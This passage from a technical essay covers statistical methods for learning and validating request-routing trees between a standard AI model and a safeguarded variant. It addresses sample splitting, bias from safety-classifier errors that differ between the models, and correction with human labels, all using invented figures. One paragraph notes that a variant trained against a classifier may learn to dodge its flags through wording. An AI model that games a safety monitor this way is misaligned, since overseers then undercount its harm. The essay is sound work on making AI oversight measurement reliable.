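A single split gives the provider an estimate for the exact tree it will deploy, and the ordinary standard error applies. But the result depends partly on which requests happened to land on each side. To reduce this dependence, the provider can repeat the process with many random splits and average the results. In cross-validation, it divides the data into, say, five folds, fits a tree to four, evaluates it on the fifth, and rotates until every request has been used once for evaluation.

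Repeated splits and cross-validation make better use of the data, but each produces several trees, which may use different rules. Their average test performance estimates how well the tree-building method works. The provider would normally deploy a final tree fitted to all the data, leaving no requests to test that tree.

| Design (invented example) | Data behind the deployed tree | Chance it wrongly diverts verified cyber traffic | Standard error of the gain | What the estimate describes |
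|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split in half | 10,000 | 10% | 0.0014 | the deployed tree |
| Many splits in half | 20,000 | 3% | about 0.0010 | trees fitted to 10,000 requests |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 20,000 | 3% | about 0.0010 | trees fitted to 16,000 requests |

The smaller standard errors depend on the trees from different splits mostly agreeing, as they would here. In general, the trees' results are correlated because they share training data, so 100 splits don't provide 100 independent tests. The *grf guide* similarly warns that its test has no exact guarantee in finite samples when it uses the same data to predict effects and to test the predictions, even with out-of-bag predictions.

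A provider that tries several splits must also average the results from all of them. If it reports only the most favourable result, it is again choosing by estimated value, so its estimate is biased upward.

Most providers can sensibly hold out part of their data for the final evaluation and use cross-validation on the rest to choose the tree's depth and other settings. If harm is so rare that a held-out half would contain only a few harmful cases, cross-validating on all the data may be better, but the provider should then say that its estimate applies to the method for fitting trees rather than to the deployed tree.

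### A procedure for a routing team

A random split of requests can fail when one person sends many similar ones. If each account sent ten near-copies, a coin toss for each request would put 99.8% of accounts in both halves. The search might build a leaf around one person's repeated attack, and the leaf would appear to work on the held-out half because that half contains copies of the same attack. The team should assign whole accounts to one side, or whole conversations if it can't link them to accounts. Different people also copy attacks from each other, so accounts that sent nearly identical text should go on the same side.

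The standard errors must reflect this grouping too. The *grf guide* analyses a trial of financial education in Brazil with around 17,000 students at 850 high schools. The trial randomised schools, so the analysis treats each school as a cluster. In routing, suppose each account stays with one arm and sends ten requests of the same kind. Even if rewards within an account had a correlation of 0.1, the correct standard error would be about 38% larger than one calculated as if the requests were independent.

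The full procedure is as follows.

1. Before anyone studies the outcomes, group the requests by account and by near-duplicate text. Randomly put half of the groups in a search part and half in a held-out part.
2. Divide the search part into five folds, keeping each group in one fold. Train the outcome model on four folds, score the requests in the fifth, and rotate. If a coin toss assigned the arms, supply the known propensity of 0.5. Rehill's review of 133 applied papers found 54 that used experiments, but only seven explained how they had handled propensities, and all seven had estimated them.
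3. Choose the features, depth and minimum leaf size by cross-validation within the search part. Athey and Imbens used five folds instead of the customary ten because a tenth of the data could leave some leaves with no cases from one of the arms.
4. Fit the final tree to the whole search part and freeze it. Write down which rule it has to beat, such as the current router or the better single arm, and by how much.
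5. Train the outcome model once more on the whole search part, use it to score the held-out requests, and estimate the tree's gain over the comparison rule. Estimate the effect in each leaf as well, and calculate all standard errors by group.
6. Deploy the tree only if it passes. If it fails, go back to the search part, and plan to collect new held-out data for the next version.

The team can look at the features of held-out requests before the test without biasing the results. Bastani and colleagues prove that inverse-propensity estimates stay unbiased when a rule depends on the test cases' features, as long as it doesn't depend on their assigned treatments or outcomes. The team can therefore check early whether its tree would divert more held-out traffic than capacity allows.

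### Searching for a rule that will pass

Held-out evaluation can detect a bad rule but can't improve it. Bastani and colleagues try to find rules that are more likely to pass this evaluation. Their method, inference-aware policy optimisation, uses both a rule's expected improvement over the policy that collected the data and its expected *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by its standard error on the test data.

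The method first trains a model to predict the average outcome under each treatment and how much outcomes vary. It then starts from the logged probabilities and moves them towards the treatments with better predictions. With two arms, the new probability that request $n$ goes to arm 1 is

$$\pi_n = \pi_n^o + \frac{N\zeta\,\tau_n}{2\eta_n},$$

cut off at zero and one. Here $\pi_n^o$ is the logged probability, $N$ is the number of test requests, $\tau_n$ is the predicted effect of arm 1 compared with arm 0, and $\eta_n$ is the variance of the inverse-propensity estimate of that effect. The setting $\zeta$ controls how bold the rule is. A request with a large, predictable effect moves quickly to one arm. A request with a noisy outcome stays close to its logged probability, so it adds little noise to the comparison.

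As $\zeta$ rises, the expected improvement increases, but the expected z-score starts to fall once any probability reaches zero or one. The rule with the highest expected improvement assigns every request to an arm with certainty. It can have a far lower z-score than a more cautious rule, and adding noisy data can lower its z-score.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a trial in which 680,000 pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. They trained on 474,667 patients and tested on 203,429. Their model predicted that sending each patient the message expected to work best for them would increase vaccination by 20%. On the test patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and wasn't statistically significant. One of their own rules had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious rule had an estimated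 increase about half as large, significant at the 99% level.

The drop from 20% to 3.5% shows large optimism, even with nearly half a million training cases. The evidence for the new method is less conclusive. Bastani and colleagues appear to have selected these two rules after plotting test results for the whole range of $\zeta$, which would somewhat overstate their statistical significance.

They also simulated placing refugees in different locations, with 24,327 people for training and 9,455 for testing. When location made no difference to anyone's relative prospects, the model still predicted large gains, but no rule achieved a significant gain on the test data. When location mattered slightly, the ordinary rule's gain still wasn't significant, but some of the new method's rules achieved similar gains that were significant at the 99% level. In other simulations, most methods succeeded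 when they had plenty of data and the true pattern was simple. As the pattern became more complex, a forest of policy trees lost more than their method did.

A two-arm router needs this method less than the flu trial did. The trial had 23 options, so only about one test patient in 23 had received the option that a deterministic rule would choose. When a coin toss assigns requests to two arms, about half of the held-out requests get the arm that any given deterministic rule would choose. The method also measures improvement over the policy that collected the data, which here is a coin toss and too easy to beat. In the invented example, leaving every request with the standard model would beat the coin toss by 0.0055. The more cautious rules also choose arms partly at random, so attackers can gain by trying again, and nobody could read such a rule as a short tree.

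A provider can use the idea without the randomness by diverting a leaf only if its estimated gain exceeds one standard error. With 10,000 requests for the search, this would reduce the chance of wrongly diverting verified cyber traffic from 10% to 1%. But it would also fail to divert the unverified cyber requests about 3% of the time, and that mistake adds four times as much regret, so the average regret would barely change. The margin also keeps traffic on the standard model whenever the evidence is weak, which is a questionable default for traffic that may be dangerous.

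### Reusing the held-out data

Held-out data give a fair test only the first time they are used. Suppose a team evaluates 20 versions of a tree on the same held-out requests, changing a feature each time it dislikes the result, and keeps the version with the best result. Choosing among the 20 trees is another search. With a standard error of 0.0014, it can add up to 0.0014 × √(2 ln 20), or about 0.0034, to the estimated gain. If all 20 trees were worthless and their errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level.

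Small revisions can do as much damage as wholesale ones. Suppose the team considers 20 changes, each switching the arm for a different twentieth of traffic, and none has a true effect. In the invented example, the estimated effect of each change on the overall value would have a standard error of about 0.0004. Roughly half would look helpful by chance. Keeping all of those would raise the rule's estimated value by about 0.0034 in total, although its true value would stay the same. The team might never notice, because each change would look minor and be supported by held-out evidence.

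This can happen without a formal search. If an engineer sees that one leaf did badly on the held-out data and removes the feature that created it, those data have influenced the next tree. Bastani and colleagues warn that choosing $\zeta$ by trial and error creates the same problem. They recommend setting it below $2\lambda/Z_{\min}^2$, where $\lambda$ is the improvement the user hopes for and $Z_{\min}$ is the z-score the rule must reach. Both numbers are known before anyone looks at the test outcomes.

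A team that expects to make several attempts can require stronger evidence from each. For 20 attempts, dividing the 5% significance level by 20 keeps the overall chance of a false success below 5%, but the estimated gain must then be 3.02 standard errors above zero instead of 1.96. That would lower the chance of confirming the real gain in the invented example from 83% to 46%. It is usually better to compare versions by cross-validation in the search part and have someone outside the team control access to the held-out part, with a record of every evaluation.

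New test data is easier to collect for routers than for clinical trials, because new requests arrive all the time. A provider with a million requests a day could randomise one in a thousand, excluding the most dangerous subjects, and collect 10,000 new held-out requests in ten days. These would again allow a fair test of the rule's value as measured by the safety classifier, although splitting cannot reveal errors that the classifier makes on both sides of the split.

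## How classifier errors change the learned rule

The calculations so far assume that the harm recorded for each exchange is correct, but that record usually comes from a safety classifier, which can be wrong. The tree that performs best by the classifier's verdicts may or may not limit real harm, depending mostly on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes about both arms.

### Equal errors in both arms

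A classifier's *sensitivity*, $s$, is its recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. If arm $w$ does harm at a true rate $h_w$, the measured rate is

$$m_w = s\,h_w + f\,(1-h_w) = f + (s-f)\,h_w.$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, start from an equivalent formula. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both arms, the false positives cancel when the provider compares them:

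$$m_0 - m_1 = (s-f)(h_0-h_1).$$

The measured reduction in harm is the true reduction times $s-f$, which is 0.79 when $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$. Switching a group is worthwhile when it reduces harm by more than $c = 0.02$, but the search diverts the group only if 0.79 times the reduction exceeds 0.02, which requires a true reduction above 0.0253. A group whose harm rate would fall by 0.024 would therefore stay with the standard model, even though diverting it would gain 0.004 per request.

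These errors don't change the tree in the invented example. The measured reduction for unverified cyber requests is 0.0474 instead of 0.06, which is still well above 0.02, and no other group should move to the safeguarded version. The tree stays the same until $s-f$ falls below one third.

Equal errors effectively raise the switching penalty from $c$ to $c/(s-f)$. A provider that knows $s-f$ can compensate by lowering $c$ in the search, here to 0.0158. As long as the safeguarded variant is never more harmful than the standard model, these errors can cause missed diversions but not needless ones, even if $s$ and $f$ vary between subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI judges are poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. A tree trained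 on their verdicts would probably divert too little financial traffic.

Equal errors also weaken the evidence for a correct tree. A held-out half of the invented data would confirm the gain from diverting unverified cyber requests about 83% of the time with true labels. The classifier's labels reduce this to about 52%, because they shrink the measured gain but leave the noise almost the same.

A sensitivity of 0.8 is realistic or slightly high. Five openly available safety classifiers caught between 65% and 76% of harmful answers in tests reported in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor did somewhat better on its own set of difficult examples.

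### Errors that depend on the arm

The two arms write differently, so there is little reason to expect the classifier to treat them alike. A safeguarded variant may answer a question about an exploit by explaining the danger and leaving out the working details. The answer is safe but full of alarming words. Suppose the classifier flags 6% of the variant's harmless answers to unverified cyber requests, and only 1% of the standard model's. Sensitivity is 0.8 for both. The measured harm rates are then

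$$m_0 = 0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.01 \times 0.92 = 0.0732,$$
$$m_1 = 0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.06 \times 0.98 = 0.0748.$$

The variant causes a quarter as much harm as the standard model, but the classifier's errors make it appear slightly more harmful. The search therefore leaves the whole group with the standard model, and the tree no longer routes the requests for which routing helps most. Harmful exchanges rise from 8 to 14 per 1,000 requests across all traffic. The classifier labels 96% of the exchanges in this group correctly, averaged over the two arms, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

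Classifier errors can also make switching look worthwhile when it isn't. Suppose the variant's harmful answers to verified cyber requests are so subtle that the classifier catches only 30% of them, and it never flags the variant's harmless answers. The standard model's answers still have $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$. Switching then lowers measured harm from 0.0258 to 0.003, even though it actually loses 0.01 per request.

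| Group (invented) | True harm rates, standard and variant | Measured harm rates | True net gain from switching | Measured net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, unverified | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.0732 and 0.0748 | +0.04 | −0.0216 |
| Cyber, verified | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.0258 and 0.0030 | −0.01 | +0.0028 |

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula, which epidemiologists have long known in other forms. Let $d_w$ be the signed error for arm $w$, meaning the measured harm rate minus the true one. Then

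$$(m_0 - m_1) - (h_0 - h_1) = d_0 - d_1, \qquad d_w = f_w(1-h_w) - (1-s_w)h_w.$$

False positives usually matter more than missed harm in this formula, because harmless exchanges are much more common. For unverified cyber requests, raising the variant's false-positive rate from 1% to 6% adds 0.049 to its measured harm. If the classifier missed all the variant's harmful answers, measured harm would fall by only 0.016.

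The tree stops diverting this group once the classifier's false-positive rate on the variant's answers reaches about 3.8%, which is less than three percentage points above its rate on the standard model's answers. If the harm rates and $c$ were all a hundred times lower, a difference of about 3 in 10,000 would be enough, and few providers could detect a difference that small.

### Evidence that judges treat models differently

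Researchers who compare the safety of AI systems have run into the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that each respond harmfully to half of all attacks. A judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rate of harmful answers is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

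*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On harmful requests that didn't try to get around safeguards, one judge assessed 45% of one model's answers correctly and 58% of another's. People labelled only answers that a different judge had flagged, so these cases are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence about routing in general, but the gap between the two models is directly relevant.

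How classifiers are trained may explain part of such gaps. In one popular training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", and Feng and colleagues found that classifiers can overlook harmful content when it appears alongside refusal wording. A safeguarded variant that declines one part of a request and answers the rest will produce this mixture more often than the standard model. Judges of general answer quality can also favour or mark down models that generate text the same way they do, according to *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026).

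*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safeguard for AI models that accept audio, reports false positives driven by an answer's topic. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them or whether the safeguard was on. The AI judge had flagged 43 of the 314 answers they labelled safe and missed 3 of the 186 they labelled unsafe. *SARSteer* concludes that the judge understates the safeguard's benefit. This is correct if the error rates are the same with and without the safeguard, because $s-f$ is then about 0.85. But the 500 answers come from both conditions, and if the judge's false positives were more common in one, the benefit could be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

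A treatment can change how accurately outcomes are measured. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined data on a care programme for high-risk patients, where an algorithm had used medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The proxy's false-positive rate was 0.37 for patients outside the programme and 0.64 for those in it, while its false-negative rate was 0.39 outside and 0.13 inside. Closer supervision probably raised enrolled patients' costs above those of other patients with the same needs. A safeguarded variant can similarly change a classifier's error rates if it changes the style of an answer as well as its danger.

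Crayton measured how much such errors distort a comparison between two conditions. Six models answered 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts pressured them in different ways. An automatic scorer recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. In one sample, its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

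A separate test used the same 300 model-question pairs under each prompt. By the scorer's labels, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which could have been chance. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels. Those labels came from another AI model, so they may contain errors too. The test is good evidence that a scorer can exaggerate an effect about fourfold. Arithmetic shows that classifier errors could also reverse the sign of an effect in safety routing, but nobody appears to have measured such a reversal.

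### How much regret the errors can add

A provider can limit the damage without knowing which exchanges the classifier gets wrong. Let $V(\pi)$ be a tree's true value, and let $\tilde V(\pi)$ be its value over all traffic if the classifier's verdicts were correct. Suppose the two differ by at most $b$ for every permitted tree. If $\pi^*$ is the best tree and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one, the true regret splits into three parts, as it did for sampling noise, with $\tilde V$ in place of the estimated value. The parts $V(\pi^*) - \tilde V(\pi^*)$ and $\tilde V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$ are each at most $b$. The remaining part, $\tilde V(\pi^*) - \tilde V(\hat\pi)$, is at most the *measured regret*, meaning the regret if the verdicts were correct, because no permitted tree has a higher measured value than the best tree for those verdicts. Therefore

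$$\text{true regret} \le \text{measured regret} + 2b.$$

More requests shrink the measured regret but not the $2b$ term, and a better proof can't remove it. If one tree is better than another by $2b$, and the classifier understates the better tree's value by $b$ and overstates the worse tree's by $b$, the two look equally good and the search may choose the worse one.

More data can make a mistake more likely. Diverting verified cyber requests causes a true loss of 0.01, but the classifier's errors make it look like a gain of 0.0028. With 20,000 requests, noise sometimes hides this small gain, and the search diverts the group in about 70% of experiments. With 200,000 requests, noise hides it less often, and the share rises to about 95%. With true labels, the share would be about 3% with 20,000 requests and almost zero with 200,000.

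Adding the same amount to every tree's measured value doesn't change which tree is chosen, so $b$ only has to cover the errors that remain after the best such adjustment. In the invented example with the 6% false-positive rate on the variant's answers to unverified cyber requests, and with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$ everywhere else, $b$ is about 0.0034, so $2b$ is 0.0068. The actual regret is 0.004, which is all that routing could have gained. The average regret from sampling noise was only about 0.00003, so collecting more data would barely help.

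Classifier errors add to the regret only on requests that the best tree and the learned tree send to different arms, however large the errors are on other requests. If the trees differ on 10% of traffic, and the classifier's estimate of the gain from switching arms on those requests is off by at most 0.0616, its errors add at most 0.0062 to the regret.

Allowing deeper trees can increase $b$ but never reduce it, because every depth-two tree is still available at depth three. An extra question may let the search isolate a small group of requests where the classifier misjudges one arm. The search looks for the largest measured gains, and some of those may result from these errors.

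*Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) similarly splits regret into a part caused by an imperfect proxy and a part caused by limited data, although its proxy stands in for a person's characteristics instead of the outcome. In both settings, a larger sample reduces only the part caused by limited data. A routing team that already has a stable tree should usually spend any additional money on measuring harm better, for instance by using human labels to correct the classifier's scores.

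### Why held-out data repeat the error

Sample splitting works because noise in the search data is independent of noise in the held-out data, but a classifier's systematic errors are the same in both. If it gives too much weight to the variant's warnings, it does so in both halves. The held-out average is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\tilde V(\hat\pi)$, and its confidence interval narrows around that value as the sample grows, even if the true value is different.

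Suppose an engineer doubts the tree that leaves all unverified cyber requests with the standard model, and uses held-out data to test diverting them. On average, the test will show a loss of 0.0216 per diverted request, so the engineer will probably drop a good idea despite following the procedure correctly. Cross-fitting and doubly robust scores don't correct this error, because both are computed as if the recorded reward were correct.

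Scoring the held-out data with a different classifier can reveal some of these errors, but agreement between classifiers isn't strong evidence that they are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a type of harmful request but consistently disagreed with the human labels. A judge was also right much less often than usual when all the other judges were wrong about an answer.

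### One classifier as both feature and reward

A provider may want to use one classifier for both the risk score that the tree splits on and the verdict that determines the reward. This is circular, because the tree learns which requests the classifier rates as dangerous and is then rewarded for reducing what the same classifier labels as harm.

In another invented case, 2% of traffic consists of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as a novelist's questions about poisons. The classifier gives these requests high risk scores. It later flags 10% of the standard model's detailed replies and 1% of the variant's vaguer ones. Diverting these requests to the variant therefore appears to reduce harm by 0.09 per request, for a net gain of 0.07. But there was no harm to prevent, so each switch actually loses 0.02. The search will find these requests easily because they have high risk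 scores.

Errors are harder to notice when the classifier doesn't recognise a new kind of attack. It gives the request a low score and probably doesn't flag either model's answer, so the attack looks like safe traffic in both the feature and the reward. The risk score will also predict recorded harm very well, partly because the same classifier produces both.

The risk score is still a good feature if something else measures harm. Errors in the score then make it less informative, and the search can detect this from the rewards. Ideally, the classifier that supplies the reward should be trained on different data from the one that produces the risk score, since similar classifiers tend to share mistakes.

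A related circularity arises if the provider trained the safeguarded variant to avoid this classifier's flags. The variant may have learned to avoid them partly by changing its wording. The classifier would then miss a larger share of the variant's harmful answers than of the standard model's, as in the hypothetical case of verified cyber requests.

### Verdicts that depend on the policy's wording

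Many safety classifiers are language models that read an exchange together with a written policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether such classifiers' verdicts change when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. The judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether each was safe. These rewrites of the policy changed sentence structure, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions to the beginning. Three annotators had to agree that each preserved the policy's meaning.

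Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate of disagreement. They also tried a more lenient policy, which should change verdicts.

| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
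| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Under the lenient policy, all but one of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content. But four of the five also responded to its layout. The sample had far more ambiguous cases than the original benchmarks, which would normally exaggerate instability, but even on clear cases alone, equivalent rewrites changed an extra 2.7% to 6.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts.

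Weng and colleagues rate GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model, as fragile, partly because 31% of its verdict changes under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. But it changed its verdicts no more often under these rewrites than on identical reruns, so most of these changes were probably random. Random changes that affect both arms equally only reduce $s-f$, so they are less of a concern for routing.

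Sensitivity to wording is more dangerous if it affects verdicts on one model's answers more than the other's. Suppose an equivalent rewrite changed 3.6% of verdicts on the variant's answers, all from safe to unsafe, and none on the standard model's. The measured benefit of switching would fall by 0.036, nearly twice $c$. Weng and colleagues did not compare two models' answers to the same requests, so how often this happens is unknown.

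A provider can easily test whether the learned tree depends on how its policy is worded. It can have the classifier score the same logged exchanges under several versions of the policy that differ in wording but not in meaning, and repeat the search for each version. If the tree changes, the classifier isn't reliable enough to choose between the resulting trees. The classifier may still be wrong if the tree stays the same, because it could make the same errors under every version.

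The provider should also use the same version of the policy for every exchange in a comparison. If the policy and the share of traffic going to each arm changed at about the same time during data collection, part of the measured difference between the arms would come from the new policy. In the tests, adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, so it seems wise to remove any label that tells the classifier which model answered.

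A judge that does well under one policy may do badly under another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the main policy and the most under a second one. Rankings of routers on public benchmarks can similarly depend on the choice of judge.

### Good overall scores, poor choices

Providers usually validate a classifier by checking how well its scores match reference labels across a large set of exchanges. This mostly tests whether the classifier can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones, but routing depends on whether it can tell which model's answer to the same request is safer.

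*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference between these abilities, using answer quality instead of safety. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

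Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts, so the judge could do fairly well overall by identifying which prompts tended to produce good answers. It also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties.

A policy tree is less vulnerable to some of these problems because it assigns one arm to a whole leaf, so random errors in individual comparisons average out over thousands of requests. But averaging doesn't restore differences that the judge's scores understate. In Landesberg's data, a one-point difference in quality between answers to the same prompt produced an average difference of only 0.18 points in the judge's scores. If a harm classifier shrank differences between the arms as much, $s-f$ would be about 0.18 and the effective penalty for a switch would rise from 0.02 to 0.11. The search would then divert no requests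 in the invented example.

Landesberg tested five judges other than GPT-5 on 500 prompts, and all had the same problem of a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%. Rescaling the scores to better match the reference labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the choices almost unchanged.

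Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked better. In a test on 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget. A provider that replays each request through both models could use direct comparisons to check whether the variant's answers in a leaf are usually safer. But the comparisons wouldn't measure how much harm falls, which the provider needs to know to weigh the reduction against $c$.

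Easy examples can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers. A safety classifier's validation set can have the same flaw if it mixes obvious malware requests with cooking questions. Agreement with people can also be misleading, since *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) finds that safety judges that agree more with human raters aren't necessarily less sensitive to superficial features of an answer. A more useful validation set for routing would contain both models' answers to the same risky requests, including many pairs in which the safer answer isn't obvious.

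## Correcting classifier scores with human labels

A provider can find out how a classifier errs by having trained reviewers judge some of the same exchanges. Reviewing every exchange would cost too much, so the provider has both *human labels* and classifier verdicts for a small sample, and only verdicts for a much larger one. There are two main ways to combine the samples. One estimates the classifier's error rates and uses them to estimate the true harm rate from the measured one. The other calculates the average difference between labels and verdicts and adds it to the measured rate.

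### Inverting the error rates

If $s_w$ and $f_w$ are the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate on arm $w$'s answers, the measured harm rate is $m_w = f_w + (s_w-f_w)h_w$. Solving for the true rate $h_w$ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and is best known in epidemiology:

$$h_w = \frac{m_w - f_w}{s_w - f_w}.$$

For the unverified cyber requests in the invented example, the classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the standard model's harmless answers and 6% of the variant's makes switching appear to increase harm slightly, with a measured reduction of −0.0016. The correction gives 0.0632/0.79 = 0.08 for the standard model and 0.0148/0.74 = 0.02 for the variant, which recovers the true reduction of 0.06.

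The provider must estimate the error rates separately for each arm. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) allows shared rates only when the errors don't depend on the group. If the provider pooled its labels, it would subtract the same $f$ from both arms and divide their difference, −0.0016, by about 0.76, so the variant would still look slightly worse.

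When the outcome is rare, a small change in the estimated false-positive rate can change the corrected rate a lot. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a health study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found a false-positive rate of 3.1%, and using it in the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But that false-positive rate came from one error among 32 people without HIV. Without that error, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%. In the routing example, assuming that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the variant's harmless answers instead of 6% raises the variant's corrected harm rate from 0.02 to 0.033.

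### Adding the average gap

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need the error rates. Let $H$ be the human label and $S$ the classifier's verdict, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For each arm, the provider averages the verdicts on the unlabelled exchanges and adds the average gap on the labelled ones:

$$\hat h_w = \bar S_w^{\,\text{unlabelled}} + \bigl(\bar H_w^{\,\text{labelled}} - \bar S_w^{\,\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

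In the example, the gap averages 0.08 − 0.0732 = 0.0068 for the standard model and 0.02 − 0.0748 = −0.0548 for the variant. The difference between these gaps is 0.0616. Adding it to the measured reduction of −0.0016 gives 0.06.

These are averages, and any one sample will be noisier. Suppose the provider has 1,000 unlabelled exchanges per arm and reviewers label a separate 500. The table compares the standard errors and the chance that a test at the 5% level would detect the true net gain of 0.04.

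| Method (invented example) | Standard error | Chance of confirming the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.0228 | 42% |
| PPI | 0.0175 | 63% |
| Human labels alone | 0.0137 | 83% |
| PPI++ | 0.0108 | 96% |

Plain PPI does worse than using the human labels alone. About four in five of the classifier's flags on the variant's answers are false alarms. The number of these false alarms varies by chance between the labelled and unlabelled samples, and PPI passes all of that variation on to the estimate.

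Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat h_w(\lambda) = \bar H_w^{\,\text{labelled}} + \lambda\bigl(\bar S_w^{\,\text{unlabelled}} - \bar S_w^{\,\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ uses the labels alone. The estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, so the provider can choose the value that minimises the noise. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled exchanges, the best $\lambda$ is $\frac{n}{n+m}$ times the covariance of $H$ and $S$, divided by the variance of $S$. In the example, it is 0.57 for the standard model and only 0.14 for the variant, whose flags are less informative. Matching the resulting standard error with labels alone would take about 800 labelled exchanges per arm.

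Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the classifier is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they kept 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labels and used two AI judges for the rest.

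Relying on the judges alone worked badly, and in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. However, by the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes alone would give intervals only 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak seem to have added nothing.

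### Correcting the rewards before the search

These formulas correct one group at a time, but the tree search needs a score for every request before anyone knows which groups it will form. The provider can correct each exchange instead. Let $q_i$ be the probability that exchange $i$ gets a human label, and let $L_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The corrected harm is

$$\tilde H_i = \lambda S_i + \frac{L_i}{q_i}\,(H_i - \lambda S_i).$$

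The provider uses $-\tilde H_i - c\,W_i$ as the reward in the doubly robust score, then runs the search as before. Suppose a tenth of exchanges get labels, $\lambda = 1$, and the classifier wrongly flags ten harmless answers, one of which is labelled. The nine unlabelled answers each count as 1 and the labelled one counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, so the ten add up to zero. The correction is right on average in any leaf the search might form, as long as the provider chooses the $\lambda$ for each exchange without using that exchange's label.

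This has the same structure as the doubly robust score, with a missing label in place of a missing arm. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly weights a human correction by inverse propensity to rank language models. It gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, and proves that with an imperfect judge, some random sampling must continue for the estimates to be reliable. This is a reason for a router to keep assigning a small share of suitable traffic at random after the tree is in use.

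With corrected rewards, the regret bounds apply to harm as reviewers judge it, and the classifier's bias no longer adds to the regret. The correction also makes the rewards noisier. If a tenth of exchanges are labeled, the variance of the variant's corrected harm in this group is about 30 times what it would be if all were labeled. A well-chosen $\lambda$ reduces this to about nine times.

The held-out data need their own labels. If a team corrected only the search data, the search could find the right tree, but the held-out test would probably still reject it.

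### Which exchanges to label

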